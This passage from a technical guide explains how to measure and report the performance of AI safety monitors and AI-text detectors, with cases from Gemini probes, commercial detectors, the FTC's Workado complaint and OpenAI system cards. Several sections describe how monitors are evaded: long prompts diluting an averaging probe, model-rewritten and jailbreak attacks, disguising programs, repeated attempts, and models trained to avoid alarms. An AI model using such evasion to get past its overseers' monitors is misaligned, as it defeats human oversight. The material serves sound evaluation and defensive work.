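Suppose the company's 200 bad trajectories were five runs on each of 40 tasks. The monitor catches all five runs on 30 tasks, two of the five on 5 tasks, and none on the other 5. That is still 160 hits in 200. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a clustered standard error that handles such groups. With a hit rate of 0.80, each task should have four hits. The steps are:

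1. Subtract the expected number of hits from the actual number for each task, giving +1, −2 or −4.
2. Square these differences and add them up over all tasks: 30 × 1 + 5 × 4 + 5 × 16 = 130.
3. Take the square root, 11.4, and divide by the number of runs, 200.

The result is 0.057, twice the 0.028 from the ordinary formula. The interval for H widens from about 74–85% to 69–91%, and the 200 runs provide about as much information as 49 independent ones.

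Evan Miller found that the correction multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but by only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The threefold increase on DROP comes from different questions that share a passage, so it doesn't show how much repeated runs of the same question matter, although *evalci* (2026), a software library for paired and clustered comparisons, cites it as an effect of repeated sampling.

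For d' or an AUC, the simplest solution is to resample whole groups in the bootstrap. In the example, the evaluator would draw 40 tasks with replacement and include all of a task's runs, both bad and benign, each time it is drawn. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because it asks each question in several paraphrases. Chen and colleagues treat the task as the group in their formal tests, so their 4,551 judgments count as evidence from 19 tasks.

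Even with correct grouping, intervals can be too narrow when there are few groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, clustered standard errors had this problem in small tests. Only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly had the right coverage at every test size.

The evaluator may also have to look for groups that the dataset doesn't mark. DeceptionBench has 300 items, 150 at a basic level and 150 with added pressure. If the second set reuses the first set's scenarios, all the intervals in the table above are probably too narrow.

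Repeated runs still help average out a monitor's randomness. Evan Miller gives an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

### Comparing two monitors

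Suppose the company tests a new monitor that catches 172 of the 200 bad trajectories, compared with 160 for the old one. If the two had been tested on different trajectories, the 6-point gain would have an interval from −1 to 13 points.

Testing both monitors on the same trajectories gives a more precise comparison, because both benefit equally from an easy set. Suppose they both catch 154 and both miss 22, the new monitor alone catches 18, and the old one alone catches 6. McNemar's test uses only the 24 trajectories on which they disagree. If the monitors were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would happen about 2% of the time. The paired interval for the gain in hit rate is 1 to 11 points. With several runs per task, the evaluator would resample tasks and recompute the difference each time.

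Averaging repeated verdicts can make a paired comparison even more precise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging over repeated answers on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, reduced the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 percentage points to 1 or 2.

Using the same cases also avoids a bias in d' that depends on the number of trials. Jeff Miller simulated 5,000 experiments in which everyone had the same true d' of 2.56, but one group had 20 trials of each kind and the other had 80. The group with fewer trials came out significantly better in 8.8% of experiments, instead of the 2.5% expected by chance.

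A significant gain in hits may still come only from a lower threshold. Suppose the new monitor also flagged 80 benign trajectories and the old one flagged 50. The new monitor's hit rate of 86% and false alarm rate of 8% give a d' of 2.49, the same as the old one's.

To check whether the new monitor also discriminates better, the company should adjust its threshold until it flags 50 benign trajectories, as the old one does. If it then catches about 160 bad ones, it was only operating at a different point on the same ROC curve. If it still catches 172, its d' is 2.73, a gain of 0.24, and it is probably a better monitor. The interval for that gain is −0.11 to 0.59 if the company treats the two d' values as independent. If the monitors share 35 of their 50 false alarms, the paired interval is 0.02 to 0.45.

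Comparing two monitors at the same F is safer than comparing their d' values at different thresholds, because d' changes along a single ROC curve when the spreads are unequal. A bootstrap of the comparison should reset both thresholds in every resample, so that the confidence interval includes the chance variation in them.

Reporting the best of many variants can inflate a hit rate by several points. If developers test 20 prompts, each with a true hit rate of 80% and its own set of 200 positives, the best one will score about 85% on average. Using the same cases for all 20 reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it, since the prompts still make some different errors by chance.

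If the evaluator has no fresh cases for testing the chosen prompt, they can divide the usual 5% significance level by the number of variants. With 20 variants the level becomes 0.25%, and the 18-to-6 split above would no longer be significant.

### Planning the test

The sample size for estimating H to within 5 percentage points is 3.84 × H(1 − H) / 0.05². For comparing two monitors, Evan Miller's formula for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size δ at the 5% level becomes

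n = 7.85 × (variance of the difference on one case) / δ².

For paired verdicts, that variance is the share of cases on which the monitors disagree, minus δ². The table gives one-sided 95% confidence limits on F.

| Aim | Assumption | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate H within 5 points | H is near 50% | 385 positives |
| | H is near 80% | 246 positives |
| | H is near 90% | 139 positives |
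| Show that F is at most 1% | The test finds no false alarms | 299 negatives |
| | True F is 0.5%, with an 80% chance of success | about 1,940 negatives |
| Show that F is at most 0.1% | The test finds no false alarms | 2,995 negatives |
| | True F is 0.05%, with an 80% chance of success | about 19,400 negatives |
| Detect a gain in H from 80% to 86% | Same cases, monitors disagree on 12% | 254 positives |
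| | Different cases for each monitor | 612 positives for each |

The rows that require no false alarms give the smallest possible tests, but a good monitor may well fail them. A monitor with a true F of 0.5% would get through 299 negatives without a false alarm only 22% of the time. The other 78% of the time, the company would conclude that it couldn't confirm the 1% limit, even though the monitor's true F is half that.

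More test cases are needed when they come in groups, such as several runs of the same task. With five runs per task and the same clustering as in the example above, estimating an H of 80% within 5 points would take about 1,000 runs on 200 tasks. Running each of 246 tasks once would give the same precision, so an evaluator who can write 46 more tasks would need about 750 fewer runs.

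## Testing whether the rates hold for new text, users and models

Larger samples narrow the interval around a rate, but that interval applies only to cases like those in the test. H, F and d' depend on both the detector and the population of cases, so all three can change when a company gains new users, upgrades its agents or takes on a different kind of work, even if the monitor stays the same.

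### Changes in the base rate, the negatives and the positives

The table shows how three separate changes would affect the running example's monitor at its current threshold. The first row is the baseline, where 1 trajectory in 1,000 is bad. In the second, misconduct is ten times as common. In the third, benign trajectories that look like misconduct grow from 10% to 30% of all benign trajectories. In the fourth, half of the bad trajectories are of a new kind, and the monitor catches only 40% of those.

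| Situation | H | F | d' | Share flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| New base rate | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 5.8% | 14% |
| New negatives | 80% | 11% | 2.07 | 11.1% | 0.7% |
| New positives | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 5.1% | 1.2% |

A new base rate changes precision but leaves H, F and d' alone. New negatives move F, and new positives move H.

The company would soon notice the new negatives, because its reviewers would get twice as many alarms. It could then reset the threshold using fresh benign trajectories, which are easy to collect. The new positives would be much harder to notice, because the number of alarms would fall only from 5,075 to 5,055 a month, far less than it varies by chance. The company would need examples of the new kind of misconduct to find out that its hit rate had dropped.

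### The Gemini probes and long prompts

Some changes affect both positives and negatives. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes that detect cyberattack requests under several such changes, including a shift from short to very long prompts. They trained most of the probes on short requests and multi-turn conversations, but set the thresholds using only short requests. The test data included four kinds of prompt absent from the training and validation data.

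No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The ordinary short requests in the training set came from one Google product, and those in the other two sets came from another. The validation set used only non-coding requests from that second product, and the test set used only coding requests.

The long benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues made the long attacks by combining short harmful requests with large amounts of code. The table gives error rates for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the same prompts.

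| Test cases | Kind seen in training? | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | yes | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | no | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short requests resembling attacks | yes | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Conversations resembling attacks | yes | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
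| **Misses** | | | | | |
| Short attacks | yes | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | no | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks | yes | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks | no | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by a model | no | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe scores every token and takes the mean, so an attack that takes up 200 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt gets about 0.02% of the weight. The probe's d' falls from 3.4 on short prompts to 0.2 on long ones, so a different threshold would probably not have helped much.

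The attention probe also takes an average, but it learns to give some tokens more weight than others. The weights add up to 1, so hundreds of thousands of lightly weighted tokens can still outweigh a few important ones. The probe raised almost no false alarms on long prompts, so it may be that its scores still separated long attacks from benign prompts and the threshold was too strict for that length.

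The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments averages its scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so unrelated text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute a high score. But the longer an ordinary prompt is, the more chances it has to produce one high score. Another probe that relied on maximum scores caught every long attack but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts, compared with 1.1% of ordinary short ones.

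An attention probe trained directly on long prompts also worked. It missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts, but training it cost 22 times as much.

A test on short prompts alone would have made the ordinary attention probe look nearly as good as the selected one. The ordinary probe missed seven of every eight long attacks, but this isn't apparent from the weighted test error either, because that figure combines all the datasets. The probe's weighted error was 3.5%, slightly better than the 3.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The long attacks are also artificial. A real long conversation may spread its harmful purpose over many passages, and a probe that relies on one incriminating window might miss it.

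### Early tests of AI-text detectors

AI-text detectors have the longest public record of how rates change between populations. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) announced a detector that caught 26% of AI-written texts in a difficult test set and flagged 9% of human-written ones. These rates give a d' of about 0.7 and a criterion of about 1.0, so the detector separated the two kinds of text poorly and flagged few of either. OpenAI warned that the detector was very unreliable below 1,000 characters and in languages other than English. The company withdrew it in July 2023, citing low accuracy.

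The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English-language exam. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a review of the mathematics of detection, reports an average false-alarm rate of 61.3%. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that the worst detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays, while the detectors seldom flagged texts by native speakers. *Who Wrote This?* cautions that these results may not apply to current detectors.

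The RAID benchmark (Dugan and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 language models and eight kinds of text, and includes altered versions of the texts. *WAVEDETECT* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare a new detector with earlier ones. Two of the earlier detectors, RADAR and Binoculars, had similar AUCs (0.83 and 0.84), but at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, RADAR caught 0.9% of the AI texts and Binoculars caught 36%.

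Liu and colleagues trained one version of their detector on nearly all of RAID and another on a subset without the altered texts. On RAID prompts held out from training, the first version had an AUC of 0.98 and the second 0.84. On text from newer versions of four model families, the first scored between 0.74 and 0.82 and the second between 0.78 and 0.88, and the second did better for every family. The ranking on RAID was therefore a poor guide to the ranking on the new texts, though these may differ from RAID in more than the model that wrote them. Fu and colleagues, who built DetectAnyLLM, similarly report that detectors with AUCs above 0.9 on older benchmarks had significant weaknesses on their newer one.

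### Current detectors, by model and genre

Commercial detectors now do far better than OpenAI's did. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them and an open detector based on the language model RoBERTa and trained to recognise GPT-2 text. They used 1,992 human passages written before 2020, in six genres from restaurant reviews to novels, and matched them with passages from each of four AI models. These are the rates when every detector flags scores of 0.5 or more.

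| Detector | False alarms | Misses, GPT-4.1 | Misses, Claude Opus 4 | Misses, Claude Sonnet 4 | Misses, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

OriginalityAI missed 14 times as large a share of Claude Opus 4's passages as of Gemini's. The threshold and the human texts were the same in both cases, so only the AI-written passages differed. RoBERTa's low miss rates mean little, because it flagged nearly everything.

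Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions of the three commercial detectors available in June 2026 on text from newer models and on different human texts. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, and OriginalityAI flagged 19. Sixteen of those 19 were fiction, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 10% for fiction and 1% for everything else. The passages came from 99 authors, five from each, so the absence of false alarms for Pangram and GPTZero is weaker evidence than it would be with 495 independent passages. If a detector treats all of one author's passages alike, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on its false-alarm rate instead of 0.6%.

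All three detectors caught at least 99% of AI passages written from a simple prompt. On a harder set of AI passages, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and OriginalityAI 18%. The misses were concentrated in scientific writing, with miss rates of 24% to 29%, compared with 1% to 5% for fiction. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pangram labelled some of the passages it missed "mixed", and counting those as detections would lower its overall miss rate on the harder set from 10% to 6%.

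### False alarms against particular writers

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) provide the best recent evidence on non-native writers in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. They ran GPTZero on the essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before applicants could have used ChatGPT. They found no evidence of a higher false-alarm rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

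Liang and colleagues may still have been right about the detectors of 2023. Isley and colleagues used a newer detector and counted only its high-confidence verdicts, which amounts to a strict threshold. GPTZero also gave them free access to its software. Length may also matter, since their essays were 250 to 500 words long. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, responded to the 2023 findings by reporting a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum.

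False-alarm rates still depend heavily on the choice of detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, using 135,389 pairs of texts from before and after professional human editing. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered MAGE's from 17% to 8%. The writers and the content were the same, so these detectors must be responding partly to style.

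Park and colleagues included no AI texts, so their results can't show whether a detector with a false-alarm rate of 100% is bad at separating AI text from human text or just has an unsuitable default threshold. The results also can't show whether a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0% catches any AI text. The study had no native writers for comparison, and one of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

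These studies measure false alarms on old writing because it is certain to be human. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 14.9% of the original academic texts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, with much higher rates outside science and engineering. Nobody knows how many of those authors used AI. If people have picked up phrasing from AI text, false-alarm rates on old essays may understate the rates for today's students. Essays written under supervision would be a better test.

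### Short texts

Suppose a detector's score is the average of a value computed for each token. Averages over fewer tokens vary more, so a threshold set on long human texts will flag more short ones. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive the size of the effect. The standard deviation of the average is proportional to 1/√n for a text of n tokens. If a threshold gives a false-alarm rate of α at n₀ tokens, it lies z(1 − α) standard deviations above the human mean at that length. At n tokens, the same threshold lies only z(1 − α) × √(n/n₀) standard deviations above it, so

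F at n tokens = 1 − Φ(z(1 − α) × √(n/n₀)).

A threshold set to flag 5% of human texts of 200 tokens should therefore flag 21% of those with 50 tokens and 36% of those with 10. Janga and Zhan measured rates of 17% and 29% at those two shorter lengths for Binoculars.

The formula assumes that the average human score is the same at every length. For a simpler detector, which scores text by its probability under a language model, the average human score was much lower for short texts, so the threshold set at 200 tokens flagged only 1% of human texts at 10 tokens. An evaluator who knows only that the texts will be shorter can't predict whether F will rise or fall.

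Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the false-alarm rate back to 5% on average, but short texts still contained too little evidence for reliable detection. At 10 tokens, Binoculars caught 11% of AI texts and the simpler detector caught 4%, which is no better than chance. At 200 tokens, they caught 59% and 36%.

At 50 tokens, the simpler detector flagged 13.2% of human-written passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from news articles, even with a threshold set for that length. At 200 tokens, it caught 61% of passages by a Llama model but only 12% of those by a Mistral model.

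### Pooling results from several domains

Evaluators often combine cases from several domains and compute one AUC, which can be much lower or much higher than the AUC in any single domain.

Suppose a company monitors customer-service agents and coding agents, and tests the monitor on 100 bad and 100 benign trajectories of each.

| | Benign scores | Bad scores | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 1 to 2 | 3 to 4 | 1 |
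| Coding | 5 to 6 | 7 to 8 | 1 |
| Both together | 1 to 6 | 3 to 8 | 0.75 |

The monitor separates bad trajectories from benign ones perfectly within each domain, but every benign coding trajectory scores higher than every bad customer-service one. Those comparisons make up a quarter of all bad-benign pairs, so the pooled AUC is 0.75. No single threshold works well for both domains. A threshold of 2.5 catches all the misconduct but flags half of the benign trajectories, all of them from coding agents. A threshold of 6.5 raises no false alarms but misses all the misconduct in customer service. Using 2.5 for customer service and 6.5 for coding would eliminate every error.

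Jabarian and Imas found a similar pattern with OriginalityAI. Its AUC on Claude Opus 4's passages was at least 0.98 in every genre, but the best threshold was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés. At a common threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 37% of the passages. With a separate threshold for each genre, it missed at most 4.4% in any genre, but Jabarian and Imas chose those thresholds using the test passages themselves, so the miss rates would probably be higher on new passages. A lower common threshold would also have caught many of the missed passages, since the detector missed far fewer when they allowed false alarms on 1% of human texts.

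Pooling can also make a useless monitor look good. Suppose a monitor scores every coding trajectory higher than every customer-service one, but orders the trajectories at random within each domain. The test set has 90 bad and 10 benign coding trajectories, and 10 bad and 90 benign customer-service ones. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on medical prediction, writes the overall AUC as a weighted sum of the AUCs from comparing each group's positives with the negatives of the same or another group. Each weight is the first group's share of all positives times the second group's share of all negatives.

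| Positive from | Negative from | Share of pairs | AUC for these pairs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| Customer service | Customer service | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| Coding | Customer service | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Customer service | Coding | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled AUC is 0.90, although the monitor's scores only distinguish one kind of agent from another. A tester could easily get the same result with AI-text detectors by taking most of the AI texts from one genre and most of the human texts from another.

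Matching AUCs within groups don't rule out either problem. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) gives an example in which two groups have the same within-group AUCs, but comparisons between the groups come out very differently. Group AUCs are also a poor guide to how one threshold affects each group, because the threshold falls at a different point in each group's scores. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) therefore recommends comparing groups at the threshold people will use, by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate in each group. Reporting the two rates separately is better still.

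Pooled hit rates and false-alarm rates are easier to interpret than a pooled AUC. The pooled hit rate is the average of the domains' hit rates, weighted by the number of positives in each domain. The pooled false-alarm rate is the average of their false-alarm rates, weighted by the number of negatives. A reader who has the rates for each domain can recompute both averages for a different mix of domains.

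### People and models that adapt

The hit rate on a fixed test does not measure how well a detector catches people or models that adapt to it, because the test cases were produced before the detector could influence them. In use, people who want to avoid an alarm can change what they do, and so can a model if its training rewards it for not triggering one. This lowers the hit rate without changing the false-alarm rate, so the drop is hard to see from the number of alarms.

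Even a fixed set of disguised cases can show how far the hit rate might fall. When Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through a commercial program meant to disguise AI text, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. This comparison covers only one disguising program and the detectors as they were in 2025. Jabarian and Imas expect an arms race and propose regular public audits so that users can reset their thresholds.

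Other researchers are more pessimistic. *Commercial AI Text Detectors Lack Robustness for High-Stakes Environments* (FICS Research, University of Florida, 2026) found that commercial detectors are too easy to evade to be used for judging academic misconduct. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the Gemini probes, and they cite work arguing that preventing such attacks may be impossible.

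An attacker is more likely to get past a monitor by trying repeatedly. If a monitor catches each attempt with an independent probability of 90%, someone who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one past it. But the monitor will flag about nine of the ten, so a company that counts alarms per user has a good chance of noticing them, while one that only blocks individual requests may not.

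## Checking a published claim of detection performance

Most people who rely on a detector never see its scores or its test cases. They have a paper, a product page or a system card (a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safeguards), and it may contain only one or two percentages. A reader can still learn a lot from those by working through five steps:

1. Find out what the detector should flag, and whether the rates count sentences, texts, turns or whole runs.
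2. Rebuild the two-by-two table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.
3. Compute H, F, d' and c.
4. Find out who chose the threshold, and whether they used the test cases to choose it.
5. Apply a base rate that is plausible for the intended use, and work out what share of the alarms would be true.

The second step often takes some algebra, because many reports give only accuracy, precision and recall (the hit rate, H). For every positive in the test, the detector makes 1 − H misses and H × (1 − precision) / precision false alarms. Multiplying these errors per positive by the share of positives gives the overall error rate, 1 − accuracy. So

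share of positives = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − H) + H × (1 − precision) / precision].

F is then the number of false alarms per positive, times the ratio of positives to negatives.

### Workado's 98% accuracy

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, advertised a detector that could tell AI-written from human text with 98.3% accuracy. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the claim was false or unsubstantiated. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the figure came from the model behind the product, which two students in Norway had trained for an undergraduate thesis and put online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT. The case ended in a settlement, so the FTC's account remains an allegation, but the students' results are public.

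The product page was unclear about what counts as a positive. It advertised that the detector would catch AI-written text and also flag human writing that sounded robotic. By that definition, flagging a person's robotic-sounding writing counts as a hit instead of a false alarm. The product also coloured each sentence red, orange or green, while the students had tested their model on whole abstracts with only two possible answers.

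Sivesind and Winje, in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, report an accuracy of 0.982 on research abstracts, with a precision of 0.968 and a recall of 0.997. The recall implies 0.003 misses per AI-written abstract, and the precision and recall together imply 0.033 false alarms, for a total of 0.036 errors per AI-written abstract. The accuracy implies 0.018 errors per abstract overall, and dividing 0.018 by 0.036 gives 0.50, so half of the test abstracts were AI-written. If there were 3,000 abstracts, as Sivesind and Winje's summary suggests, the model caught about 1,495 of 1,500 AI abstracts and flagged about 50 of 1,500 human ones.

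Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain-language text. According to the FTC, the students' best accuracy on a mix of non-academic human and AI texts was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI texts. The complaint doesn't give the share of AI texts. If both figures come from one test, the model flagged about 4% of the human texts if half the texts were AI-written, or about 11% if 40% were.

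| | Research abstracts | Non-academic text (assuming an equal mix) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 74.5% |
| Hit rate | 99.7% | 53.2% |
| False-alarm rate | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| d' | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Precision if 1 text in 10 is AI-written | 77% | 58% |

On these assumptions, the false-alarm rate barely changed between the two kinds of text, and nearly all of the loss came from a lower hit rate. The last row also shows that "98% accurate" would mislead a professor even about research abstracts, because humans would have written almost a quarter of the flagged ones.

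The complaint doesn't mention a threshold, but it alleges that Workado never tested the detector on the kind of text its customers submitted, or on text from the other AI models named in its advertisements, such as Claude and Bard.

The FTC itself reported a hit rate as an accuracy. When it announced the proposed settlement, it gave the product's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content as 53%, and an official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the share of AI texts caught, and the complaint gives the accuracy as 74.5%. A coin toss would flag half of the AI texts and half of the human texts. If the test set contained equal numbers of each, this model flagged AI texts about 13 times as often as human ones.

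The complaint makes the coin-toss comparison more carefully, applying it to a user who submits only AI-written copy to see whether it would pass as human. With no human texts, accuracy equals the hit rate, so the comparison is fair.

### Two monitors in OpenAI's 2026 system cards

OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports figures for a monitor for detecting dangerous cybersecurity work. A fast classifier picks out everything related to cybersecurity and passes it to a second model, which checks whether it is harmful or "high-risk dual-use", meaning advanced techniques that could help attackers as well as defenders. Both categories count as positives. On a deliberately hard test, the second model had a recall of 77.8% and a precision of 37.1% on users' prompts, and a recall of 88.8% and a precision of 24.1% on the assistant's responses.

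Without an accuracy figure or the number of cases, a reader can't rebuild the table. Recall and precision are enough to calculate the number of false alarms per positive case, which is 1.32 for prompts and 2.80 for responses. The false-alarm rate also depends on what share of the test cases were positive.

| Share of positives in the test | Prompts: F | Prompts: d' | Responses: F | Responses: d' |
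|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 2.2 | 15% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 15% | 1.8 | 31% | 1.7 |
| 20% | 33% | 1.2 | 70% | 0.7 |

The same published figures could therefore describe a fairly good monitor or a poor one. Flagging responses at random gives a precision equal to the share of positives, so if 24% of the test responses were positives, the monitor would have done no better than chance. The share was presumably well below 24%, but the card doesn't give it.

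| Recoverable from the card | Not recoverable |
|---|---|
| The positive class, and that cybersecurity experts labelled the cases | The number of positives and negatives |
| The hit rate on hard cases | The hit rate on ordinary attacks |
| False alarms per true alarm in the test (1.7 for prompts, 3.1 for responses) | F, d' and c |
| That OpenAI favoured recall over precision | How it set the second model's decision boundary, and on what data |
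| A recall above 90% for the fast classifier on cybersecurity content | The hit rate of the two stages together |

The figure in the last row partly restates a target, because OpenAI set the fast classifier's threshold to reach a recall of at least 90%. Multiplying it by 88.8% to estimate that the two stages together catch about 80% of dangerous responses could mislead, because the 90% covers all cybersecurity content, and the classifier may recognise an obvious attack more often than a vague question about passwords.

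The test cases probably make the monitor look worse than it is in ordinary use, because they include attacks that an earlier version missed and borderline cases between high and low risk. To estimate the precision on real traffic, a reader has to guess both the base rate and F. If 1 in 1,000 prompts reaching the monitor were dangerous, the precision would be about 0.5% with an F of 15%, and 7% with an F of 1%. OpenAI lists limited precision among its remaining risks, because false alarms can delay the discovery of real attackers.

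The card also reports that people hired to attack the system sent in 279 reports of content they said the monitor should have blocked, and experts confirmed 132 of them. That 47% is the share of reports that experts confirmed, though it could easily be mistaken for a miss rate. The miss rate can't be calculated from these figures because nobody counted the attempts that the monitor blocked.

The April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 describes the cybersecurity monitor again but gives no rates for it. OpenAI reports recall, but not precision or a false-alarm rate, for a different monitor that looks for misaligned behaviour by coding agents inside the company. This monitor rates severity from 0 to 4, and people mainly review behaviour rated 3 or 4.

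| Test cases | Rated 3 or higher | Rated 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 21 real transcripts labelled severity 3 | 97.6% | not given |
| 63 real transcripts labelled borderline severity 3 | 69% | 98.2% |
| Severity 3 cases, with their category removed from the monitor's instructions | under 50% | 95% |

Recall alone is weak evidence, but the card also reports results from simulated continuations of OpenAI's internal coding work, where the monitor rated about 0.01% of turns as severity 3 and none as severity 4. False alarms can't outnumber alarms, so if misconduct is rare, F on that traffic is at most about 0.01%, or 10 false alarms per 100,000 turns. The precision remains unknown, because anywhere from none to all of those 10 alarms could be false.

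The hit rate is the less certain of the two. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of the 21 transcripts, so 97.6% means 205 of 210 ratings, but there are still only 21 cases. Even if the monitor had caught all 21 every time, its true miss rate could be as high as 13%. OpenAI doesn't explain how it found those transcripts. If it used the monitor or an earlier version of it, the reported hit rate would be too high. The last row of the table is probably the most useful to a sceptical reader, because it suggests that the monitor would rate more than half of new kinds of serious misconduct below the level that people mainly review.

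### Errors in the reporting itself

Some published figures are calculated correctly but still misleading. Accuracy is misleading when one kind of case is rare. If 1% of trajectories are bad, the running example's monitor is 94.9% accurate, while a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. An accuracy figure means little until the reader compares it with the share of cases in the larger class.

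F1 combines precision with the hit rate:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms).

The F1 formula leaves out correct rejections, so the score depends heavily on the share of bad cases. The running example's monitor has an F1 of 0.86 when half the cases are bad, 0.78 in the company's test, 0.24 when 1% are bad and 0.03 when 0.1% are bad. A monitor that flags everything gets 0.67 when half the cases are bad. Pooling different kinds of text into one score can also hide a weakness on one of them. One of Sivesind and Winje's detectors, trained on both Wikipedia introductions and research abstracts, had an F1 of 0.993 on a mixed test but 0.829 on the abstracts.

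"False positives: 5%" can mean that 5% of the negatives were flagged, which is the false-alarm rate, or that 5% of the alarms were false, so a reader needs to check which total the percentage refers to. The two figures can differ widely. OpenAI's precision of 24.1% on responses means that 76% of the alarms in that test were false, but the false-alarm rate would be only 15% if 5% of the responses were positives.

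A report can also reverse the positive class. If the company counted benign trajectories as positives, its monitor would have a "hit rate" of 95%, a precision of 96% and an F1 of 0.95, compared with 80%, 76% and 0.78 under the usual definition. The d' would still be 2.49, so a reader couldn't detect the switch from it, but c would change from 0.40 to −0.40.

Safety results are often given as rates of good outcomes, which makes changes in rare failures look small. OpenAI reports that in simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of messages within its policy fell from 97.7% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 93.7% for GPT-5.5, so the share that broke the policy nearly tripled, from 2.3% to 6.3%.

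Leaving out undecided cases makes a detector look better than it is. Suppose a monitor answers "unsure" on 40 of the company's 200 bad trajectories and 100 of its 1,000 benign ones. It flags 144 bad trajectories and 27 benign ones among the rest.

| Treatment of "unsure" | H | F | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90% | 3.0% | 3.2 |
| Counted as no alarm | 72% | 2.7% | 2.5 |
| Counted as an alarm | 92% | 12.7% | 2.5 |

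In use, the company has to do something with the unsure cases, so one of the lower rows describes the performance it will get. Evaluators create the same problem when they drop cases on which their annotators disagreed, since those tend to be the hard ones.

People comparing detectors often confuse differences in discrimination with differences in threshold. For research abstracts, Sivesind and Winje mark a RoBERTa-based model as best on recall (0.997) and Bloomz-3b as best on accuracy (0.984). Rebuilding the tables gives false-alarm rates of 3.3% for RoBERTa and 1.7% for Bloomz, so the higher recall came with about twice as many false alarms. RoBERTa's d' is 4.6 and Bloomz's is 4.3, but with about 1,500 abstracts of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance.

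Reporting an AUC without an operating point avoids this problem but leaves out the hit and false alarm rates that users will experience. Those rates can differ greatly between detectors with the same AUC.

| Error | How it shows | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unbalanced data | High accuracy, with no share of positives | The four counts, and the accuracy of never raising an alarm |
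| F1 depends on the mix | F1 scores from different tests side by side | H and F for each kind of case |
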